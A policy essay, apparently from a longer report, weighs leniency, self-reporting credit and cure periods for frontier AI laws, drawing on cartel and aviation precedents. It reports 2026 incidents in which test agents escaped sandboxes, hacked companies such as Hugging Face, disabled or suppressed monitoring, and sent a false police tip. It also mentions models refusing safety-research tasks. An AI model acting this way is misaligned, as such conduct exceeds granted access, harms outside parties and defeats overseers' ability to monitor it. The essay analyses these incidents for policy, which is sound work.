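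More applications could mean that the department was catching a larger share of cartels or that there were more cartels to catch. Miller tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using 20 years of federal cartel cases. Cartel discoveries rose around the time of the new policy and then fell below their earlier level. If leniency only made cartels easier to catch, discoveries should have stayed high. The later fall suggests that fewer companies were forming cartels.

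Miller estimates that leniency led to 59% fewer new cartels and a 62% higher rate of detection. These estimates depend on his model, since nobody can observe the cartels that were never caught. Some of the later fall in detected cartels could also have come from cartels learning to hide better.

Leniency from prosecutors also doesn't stop customers from suing. Cartel members in the United States normally owe customers three times what the customers lost. In 2004 Congress reduced this to the actual losses for leniency applicants that help the victims with their lawsuits, because the threat of triple damages discouraged confessions. Leniency applications nevertheless fell in many countries after 2015, and lawyers often blame the growth of private lawsuits.

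### Pilots and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details, then shares the lessons with the whole industry. The program has since received roughly two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

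The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who sent them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspension on someone who reported it to NASA within 10 days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years.

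Air travel has become much safer since NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, but better aircraft, training and navigation all contributed, so no one can say how much the reports helped. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how often an error happens, because people choose what to report. The program's clearest achievement is getting people to describe mistakes that hurt nobody, the events a frontier AI regulator is least likely to hear about.

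It protects individuals, though, and an AI developer is a company. A pilot who reports an error loses little, while a developer that reports a disabled monitor may lose customers. The FAA has a separate program for airlines that disclose their own violations, which requires them to stop the violation and agree on a lasting fix.

### What the better schemes share

People and companies usually report their own violations when they have reason to think someone else will. A cartel member worries that another member will report the cartel, and a pilot knows that the copilot and the controller saw the same mistake. The EPA's self-reporting policy attracted facilities that had recently been inspected. By contrast, clinical trial sponsors could usually wait for a letter from the FDA, and many did.

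The reward for self-reporting also has to end once the authority knows about the violation. The first cartel member to confess gets immunity, and the EPA gives no credit for a violation it was about to find. A right to cure instead offers leniency after the authority has found the violation. Even so, the high compliance of large websites in California shows that some firms obey without either kind of pressure.

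Exclusions from leniency need to be clear, but they don't have to cover every serious violation. Price-fixing is a serious crime, and leniency appears to have reduced it. The EPA's exclusion for serious harm may partly explain why so many of the violations reported to it concern paperwork. NASA's exclusion of accidents loses much less information, because investigators examine a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. A frontier AI law could similarly withhold leniency for harm that would become public anyway, while offering it for dangerous faults that only the developer knows about.

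A frontier developer that disables a monitor has no partner who might confess first, but its employees might report it. Under the Justice Department's 2025 policy, a company can still qualify for full leniency if an employee reports misconduct internally and then reaches the government first, as long as the company makes its own report within 120 days of the internal complaint. This gives the company a reason to take the complaint seriously, although 120 days is eight times as long as California allows for reporting a critical safety incident.

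## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about disclosure?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require a report, but the state sued OpenAI in November under older, broader laws. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed similar incidents, though Google did so after a newspaper had started asking questions. Supporters of either leniency or prompt penalties can cite these events, which are better evidence of how faults become public than of which enforcement rule works.

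### From the first signs to the first announcement

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products to measure what the models could do.

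| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then repairs the affected system and resumes testing |
| July 10–13 | Agents find exposed login credentials and break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose models carried it out |
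| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI discloses that the models also used four accounts on other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a group of outside researchers publish reports |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

Others were already looking for the culprit when OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and had a log of more than 17,000 events.

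OpenAI and California give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised the alert on July 19 and that staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own admission, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Even if OpenAI's version is right, Hugging Face's announcement probably helped, because staff had to know of a break-in elsewhere to link their alert to it.

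The earlier signs are more troubling. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. They therefore could not have reported it. Medical device rules start the reporting period when any employee becomes aware of an event. If an AI law did the same and covered the behavior seen in late May, even a 30-day deadline would have expired before the break-in.

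### Two reports and a pause in training

OpenAI's first announcement left a lot out, and other AI executives publicly demanded more. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. Four days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the four accounts on other services, along with "a few" more that its models had accessed during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

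The technical report of August 26 gave much more detail. OpenAI admitted that it had software for reading its models' written reasoning and flagging misbehavior, but had not run it on these tests. It estimated that the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. So OpenAI learned of the problem late partly because it wasn't monitoring the tests, though there's no sign that it avoided monitoring them for fear of the law.

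The same day, two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research published an independent report based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, July 7 to 13, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a later post. That period leaves out the signs from May and most of the week in which the agents attacked OpenAI's own network. OpenAI described both in its own report, so for those weeks the public has mainly the company's account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also drew attention to what OpenAI had still not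 disclosed.

OpenAI also paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. By the end of September, it had announced a pause in training its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). None of these accounts mentions an order from a regulator, although SB 53 gives large developers a legal reason to follow their own safety frameworks.

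The pauses give a rough idea of what a serious fault costs. OpenAI said the extra security work brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". For a company deciding whether to disclose a fault like this one, a maximum fine of $1 million would matter little compared with the cost of stopping its largest training run.

### Why California's law did not require a report

California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured, so the closest category was the one for models that deceive their developer. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test falls under that category's exception for tests designed to provoke deception.

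State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. Under SB 53 as it stands, OpenAI could have said nothing to the state about the attack without breaking the reporting rule, so there would have been no violation to cure or penalize.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare), concludes that the incident was reportable under the EU's act but that future ones may not be. One likely reason is that the EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so an attack that damages another company's systems can qualify even if nobody is hurt. A model that escaped but damaged nothing might not be covered.

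OpenAI did inform the European AI Office, but this is weak evidence that the legal duty worked. OpenAI had also announced the incident publicly, so telling one more authority revealed little. And the attack took place in July, a few weeks before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers like OpenAI.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. One expert suggested that the changes might protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for such measures.

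The proposal has merit whatever the motive behind it, because a duty to monitor would remove the advantage a developer gains by not reading its logs. The duty would also have applied to the tests that OpenAI left unmonitored in July. But if the definition of a reportable incident stayed the same, a developer could detect another attack like this one and not have to tell the state.

### The suit under older laws

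State officials began asking questions within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company on August 3. One was the attorney general of Texas, whose AI law gives companies a right to cure. The group also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report harmful conduct and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

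The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) then issued a subpoena that defined its subject partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's report, and also covered related events. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader investigation into the hacking risks of its models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

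Bonta sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's admission. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and of making deceptive public promises about safety. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

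*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had not made this public. The state says OpenAI officials told it the number. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

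OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organizations and a new framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models. It also said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted one misleading promise as a separate violation for each of 100,000 customers, each defendant would owe $250 million.

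A right to cure in SB 53 would not by itself have stopped this suit, because a cure clause normally limits penalties only under its own statute, and Bonta sued under different ones. To protect developers from suits like this, a legislature would have to extend the clause to unfair-competition and nuisance claims about the same events. That would also give companies time to correct false assurances about safety, which is much harder to justify than extra time to file a form.

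The suit also makes the law less predictable for developers. SB 53 lists the incidents they must report, while "public nuisance" and "unfair" are broad terms that courts apply case by case. A developer might meet every deadline in SB 53 and still face a suit over the same test.

### Has California enforced SB 53?

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 itself. The first page of the complaint against OpenAI cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance laws. But the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice, so an SB 53 violation could still be part of the case.

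The state already had a possible test case from February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous.

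The dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company that writes its own framework. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published the framework and the model's risk rating.

### What other developers disclosed

Other incidents came to light over the following months. Some had happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
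|---|---|
| Anthropic's models hack three organizations during testing | Anthropic announced it |
| A Meta model hacks another company during testing | Meta announced it, about a week after Anthropic had disclosed the same problem with a test environment |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in May | Google confirmed it after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal on June 18 | Australia's prime minister announced it after a call with OpenAI's chief executive |
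| OpenAI's agents use several US government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI announced it; the same day, the research group Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack another government site |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to a police website in July | Anthropic announced it in October |

The first five rows come from ABC News. In the Australian case, the prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to disclose the incident. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

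A single contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Once Anthropic had described a fault in a test environment, Irregular's other customers had reason to expect questions about their own tests. This gave them some incentive to disclose problems themselves, although nobody was offering immunity in return.

Anthropic's October disclosure is the closest comparison with OpenAI's. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

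In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the time Anthropic took to notice the tip.

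These cases are almost certainly a small part of the total. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developer's own investigation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders can sometimes learn about an internal fault from an employee, but a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safe it is for employees to speak up. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

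The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

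An outsider can't tell from this who is right. A company that lets evaluators onto its premises needs some rules about what staff may share with them, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. But the effect on other employees is much the same either way. Someone who sees in the logs that a monitor was disabled, and isn't sure which conversations the company allows, may decide to tell no one outside.

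SB 53 would protect only some of those conversations. It bars a developer from punishing certain safety staff for taking serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or people with responsibility inside the company, but it does not cover concerns taken to an evaluator such as METR. A legislature that wants employees to make concealment riskier could extend the protection to reports made to approved evaluators.

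### Does suing a company after it discloses teach silence?

Some of the evidence suggests that it does. Bonta's complaint draws on material that OpenAI chose to publish. According to Boone, it cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which closely resembles the engineer's discovery on day 0. OpenAI disclosed a fault that outsiders would have struggled to find, and about six weeks later the attorney general used it in a lawsuit. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI officials, according to the state.

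The opposite view is that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face because it had little choice. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and the police had the case. Suppose an immediate announcement costs a developer $10 million in lost business, and exposure after months of concealment costs $30 million. Leaving fines aside, the announcement is cheaper once the chance of exposure passes one in three, and by July 16 the chance was surely higher. OpenAI would have had good reason to come forward under notice-and-cure, immediate enforcement or no law at all.

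This second view also fits the Google and Australian cases, and it explains why OpenAI's account grew in stages as people asked for more. It doesn't explain every disclosure, because nothing in ABC News' timeline suggests that an outsider forced Anthropic to reveal its three intrusions, and OpenAI reported the disabled monitoring without any known prompting. Both companies may have wanted to look responsible while public attention was intense, or to disclose the incidents before they leaked.

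Nobody can yet measure how California's lawsuit affects disclosure, because every disclosure described here came before November 16. The cases all became public within a few months of one famous attack and involve only four companies, three of which used the same contractor. None of the incidents was clearly reportable under SB 53, and none took place under a law that gave the developer a right to cure a missing report. We also can't compare them with incidents that companies kept hidden.

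Even a few cases can disprove a general claim, though. Developers sometimes reveal embarrassing faults without a promise of immunity, so immunity isn't always necessary for disclosure. Falling outside a narrow reporting law did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit.

A lawyer at another developer could draw two different lessons from the complaint. Bonta objects to partial answers and false assurances as well as to the attack itself, so the lawyer might advise the company to give the state a complete list of incidents when asked. But the state knew to ask for OpenAI's list only after the attack had become public, so the lawyer might instead advise the company not to keep such a list.

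## Which violations can be cured, and who can verify it?

A frontier developer can cure a missing document by publishing it, and anyone can check that it has. It can't cure the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thieves keep their copies. Broken safety promises and faults inside a model are harder to classify, since a developer may sincerely believe it has fixed the problem when nobody can confirm that it has. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, and the federal FRONTIER Act would add a 30-day procedure for responding to an assessor's findings. Neither sets a deadline for confirming that a repair works.

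Nobody has measured how long the fixes in this table take, so the times are rough estimates.

| What went wrong | Can the developer undo it? | Time to fix | What happens during a 30- or 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete document | Usually | Hours, or months if the work behind it is missing | People use the model without the information |
| Misleading statement | Partly | Days | People keep relying on it |
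| Departure from its own framework | Sometimes | Days to months | The model may run without a promised safeguard |
| Unreported incident | It can file the report but can't restore the lost time | Hours | Nobody else can prepare for the same fault |
| Stolen or released weights | No | No fix exists | Copies spread |
| Harm to outsiders | Rarely | Varies | The harm may continue or recur |

A developer violates the state frontier laws if, for example, it ignores its own security promises or fails to report a qualifying incident. Theft and harm to outsiders are not in themselves violations by the developer, and curing a violation would not undo the theft or harm.

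### Documents and statements

Some violations are only paperwork errors. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois requires large developers to publish their summaries of catastrophic risk in a machine-readable format, while California and New York do not. A developer that posts scanned pages can replace the file in an afternoon, and the delay will have harmed almost nobody.

A missing document takes longer to supply if the developer never did the work it describes. In all three states, a large developer must publish its risk assessments for a new model no later than the model's release. Suppose a developer misses that deadline, the attorney general notices the omission after two weeks, and the developer then has 60 days to cure. Customers could use the model for 74 days before anyone outside the company saw the assessments.

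At the current pace of releases, a report that arrives after 74 days may describe a model that a newer one has already overtaken. Bullock dates the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model to April 2026, and by June 12, at most 72 days later, the public had access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. These two dates don't establish the pace of the whole industry.

A developer can correct a misleading statement within days, but by then some customers will have bought the model because of it, and officials may have decided not to investigate. A cure period is also harder to justify for a misleading statement than for a missing form, because the state laws already excuse a statement that was both honest and reasonable. A right to cure would therefore mostly help developers that had been dishonest or careless.

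### Broken promises

A developer that skipped a test its framework requires can run the test later, but if the model fails, customers may already have been using it for weeks. Other violations can't be cured. For example, a company that promised to log everything its agents did, but didn't, can't produce reliable logs afterward. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late.

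A developer could also try to cure a broken promise by changing the promise. The Illinois General Assembly's act lets a large developer make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company breaks a promise to suspend a model within 24 hours of finding that the model had disabled a monitor, then revises its framework to require only a review. The company now complies with its framework, although the model is no safer. It would still owe a penalty under immediate enforcement, but under notice-and-cure it could argue that it had fixed the violation, unless the statute required it to meet the original promise.

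### A 72-hour deadline and a 60-day wait

New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours because a warning loses value quickly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents needed only about four days to break into Hugging Face's systems. A 60-day cure period is 20 times as long as the reporting deadline, and it starts only when the attorney general learns that the developer missed the deadline and writes to it. A late report would complete the official record, but other people would have lost the chance to act on the warning.

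A cure period makes even less sense for the 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers. By day 30 or 60, the danger will probably have either passed or caused injury.

The experience of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, suggests that organizations can act much faster than a cure period requires. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems. Its *Incident Report* explains that agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed this in early August. A developer with a 60-day cure period starting on the day of discovery could have waited until September 26. But AISI had less to lose by disclosing, because it is a public body with no product to sell.

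### Weights and outsiders

After its weights are stolen, a developer can change its passwords and repair the weakness the thieves used, but it can't recall the copies. A prompt report is still useful because police can look for the thieves and likely targets can strengthen their defenses. Under the Illinois act, however, unauthorized access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might have no duty to report a theft until somebody gets hurt.

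Some developers deliberately release a model's weights so that anyone can download and modify it. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, gives such a release as an example of a change significant enough to require a new public report. A developer that forgot the report could publish it a month later, but if the report revealed a danger, the developer could not withdraw the model from people who had already downloaded it.

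A developer couldn't reliably protect downloaded copies of an open-weight model in advance either. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard was effective, but it might not survive fine-tuning (further training). A developer can put a better safeguard in its next version, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

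A developer can sometimes stop a continuing harm by switching off the model, but it usually can't reverse what has already happened. It may be able to pay for damaged computers, but it can't restore the privacy of someone whose medical records its AI agents have published. If a cure period spared the developer a penalty while the model kept running, outsiders would suffer any further harm the model caused during that period.

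### Has the model stopped doing it?

A company whose model has disabled its monitor might repair the problem in two ways. If someone mistakenly gave the model permission to turn the monitor off, the company can remove that permission, and an inspector can check the settings. The company could instead retrain the model not to try, but then an inspector can only test the model and see whether it tries again.

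Passing tests is weak evidence of a cure when the fault is rare. Suppose the original model disabled its monitor in one run out of 1,000. If the retraining did nothing, 500 test runs would still have about a 61% chance of showing no problem. The company would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, assuming the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

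Hochberg (2026) warns in *Fixed or just hidden?* that training a model against the misbehavior a monitor detects may hide that misbehavior instead of removing it, so fewer alarms do not prove that a violation has been cured.

A model's refusals can also limit what outside testers learn. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety-related work. A refusal shows little about what the model would have done if it had accepted.

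A careful tester could therefore certify that the company made the changes it promised and that the fault did not recur in a stated number of tests. This falls short of what Texas requires, which is confirmation that the violation was fixed. The certificate would also cover only the version tested, and the company might change the model again the following week.

### Who could check

An attorney general's staff can tell whether a framework is on a website, but they would need technical help and access to the model to judge whether a repair worked. A government institute such as AISI has the expertise and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. The study of the pre-release Claude model shows that such a body can examine a model before its public release. But AISI's own incident in July is a reason for caution, because a verifier that tests dangerous abilities can cause the harm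 it is trying to prevent.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first such requirement in a US state AI law. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, recommends improvements and assesses internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

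Three features make this audit a poor way to certify a cure:

- The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough.
- The section of the act that the auditor must check doesn't include the duty to report incidents. An auditor may still come across a missing report, because the framework has to cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents.
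- The act sets no deadline for acting on a recommendation. If the auditor finds a broken safeguard in March 2028, the next required audit might not examine the repair until 2029.

The auditor's access may also be too narrow. Illinois guarantees access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer can ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require audits with access to personnel and systems as well, which an auditor would need to question the engineer or test the repaired model.

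### The federal correction loop

The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits much like those in Illinois, and would add a second kind of review for "very large" developers. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate and whether the company follows them, and would report at least every six months.

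Each report would start a fixed sequence:

1. On day 0, the assessor sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, listing any failures and the corrections it recommends.
2. By day 14, the developer tells the assessor in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within seven more days, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
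4. By day 30, the developer sends the government a report that includes this opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.

This gives a company time to respond, as a cure period does, but the government knows about the fault from the first day and can order an extra assessment or take emergency action without waiting for day 30. Completing the sequence doesn't excuse a violation, so the attorney general could still seek a penalty if the assessor finds that the company broke its own framework.

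The second and third steps are weak. The assessor may approve actions that the developer only intends to take, so a good plan can earn a favorable opinion by day 21 before anything is repaired. The penalties in this part of the bill apply to missing reports, refused access and material misrepresentations, but not to a failure to make the recommended correction. A developer could apparently reply that it intends to do nothing and owe no penalty for that decision alone. Bullock made a similar objection to the bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, arguing that a company might not have to do anything meaningful about an auditor's advice.

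The bill has ways to catch a developer that promises a repair but doesn't make it. The Commerce Department may order a new assessment to see whether the developer made the corrections. If an assessor determines that the developer's account is no longer accurate, the assessor must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to reply, the assessor has seven more to give an opinion, and the developer's response must reach the government by day 21.

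All of this would take time to begin after enactment, because the department would first have to write licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the department licensed the first available one.

### Auditors who need the business

An objection to private auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. Bullock predicts a race to the bottom in Illinois, with auditors competing to cause their customers the least trouble. The state's immediate enforcement may make this worse. The act gives developers no right to cure, so a candid audit report can give the attorney general grounds to sue, which is another reason for a developer to choose a lenient auditor.

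The Illinois act tries to limit the conflict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These rules prevent open bribery, but the developer still chooses its auditor, so an auditor that writes a harsh report in 2028 could lose the job for 2029.

Bullock's remedy is federal licensing of assessors, which the FRONTIER Act would provide. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how independent the assessors were and whether there were enough of them. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the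 developer failed to make. This rule would give assessors a strong reason to document problems, though it may also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of.

But the bill would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so a merely careless assessor would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits. The developer would still choose and pay its assessor, and with so few very large developers, losing one client could ruin a small firm. A legislature could avoid this dependence by having the state assign auditors and pay them from a fee. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act.

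### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use for the worst dangers. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

If the Secretary skipped the usual notice and chance to cure because the danger was too close, the Secretary would have to explain that decision in writing and offer a chance to cure promptly after issuing the provisional order. The bill sets no minimum length for that chance, so it might last only hours. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

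Once an order is in force, a cure works quite differently from one in Texas. The model stays restricted while the developer repairs it, which gives the developer a strong reason to hurry. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, but the Secretary can issue it even if nobody knows of a fix. A developer that thinks it has solved the problem can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The order normally covers modified models too, so the developer can't escape it by releasing a slightly retrained version.

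This still depends on someone being able to tell whether the repair worked. If tests can't show that, the Secretary has to risk either keeping a safe model off the market or letting a dangerous one back on.

### Paperwork that hides a danger

Paperwork violations can be hard to separate from dangerous ones, even if the law allows time to cure only the former, because a missing document may be the only outward sign of a danger. Suppose a large developer doesn't send Illinois its quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally. The employee who prepares it may have left, or the developer may be withholding it because it would have to report that a model disabled its monitor. Officials can't tell which. If the developer is hiding the incident, a 60-day cure right would give it time to retrain the model and then file a summary that describes the problem as solved.

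Most late documents probably hide nothing, as seems true of missing clinical trial results, so the possibility that some do is a poor reason to punish every late document. An official could instead use the first letter to ask whether the company knows of any incident the document should mention, and require an answer within days. The law could penalize a false answer as a separate violation, even if the company later filed the document and cured the lateness.

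Sorting violations by danger would also give developers another question to argue over. The lawyers debating the disabled monitor already have to decide whether it is reportable. If the law distinguished paperwork from danger, they would also have to predict whether a court would treat a missing report as a late form or as a concealed hazard. Those who expected it to be treated as a late form would see less need to hurry, and the argument alone could use up the 72 hours. In Texas, a court decides whether a violation was curable only after the attorney general has sued, so a company can't be sure in advance.

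A statute could reduce this doubt by listing the curable violations, such as a wrong file format or an outdated contact address, and leaving incident reports off the list. A developer would then know it could not cure a missing incident report, however harmless the incident seemed. This would be harsh on a company that reported a trivial event a day late, although the attorney general could still decide not to sue.

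## Which design would bring early reports without weakening deterrence?

Self-reporting credit is the most promising design, provided that it comes with a heavy penalty for hiding a violation. A developer that promptly reports and corrects its own violation would pay little or nothing. A legislature could add a confidential channel for near misses and a short list of paperwork errors that companies may cure. But at California's maximum fine of $1 million, none of these rules would give a developer a reason to report a fault that costs $10 million to fix and reveal, unless the authority was almost certain to find out anyway.

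### Five rules for one disabled monitor

Suppose again that a developer's engineer reads the logs on day 0 and sees that a model has disabled its monitor. The repair would cost $6 million and the publicity $4 million, and the developer would rather avoid both costs. The authority has a 20% chance of finding out by itself. Fines in this example are much higher than they are now, at $20 million for breaking the developer's own framework, as this event did, and another $30 million for hiding the incident. The no-fault rule in the table drops both fines and keeps the report confidential.

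| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Choice on day 0 | What the authority learns, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure right for everyone | $10 million | $2 million | Stay silent | Usually nothing; if someone else tells it, a late report up to 60 days after its notice |
| Immediate enforcement, no credit | $30 million | $12 million | Stay silent | Usually nothing; if someone else tells it, it can sue at once |
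| Credit for reporting and correcting | $10 million | $12 million | Report | The basic facts within 72 hours, the cause later |
| Confidential no-fault reporting of near misses | $6 million | $2 million | Stay silent, unless it would repair the model anyway | A candid account within days, but only from willing developers |
| Cure for minor faults only | $30 million | $12 million | Stay silent | Usually nothing about the monitor; missing documents soon after a notice |

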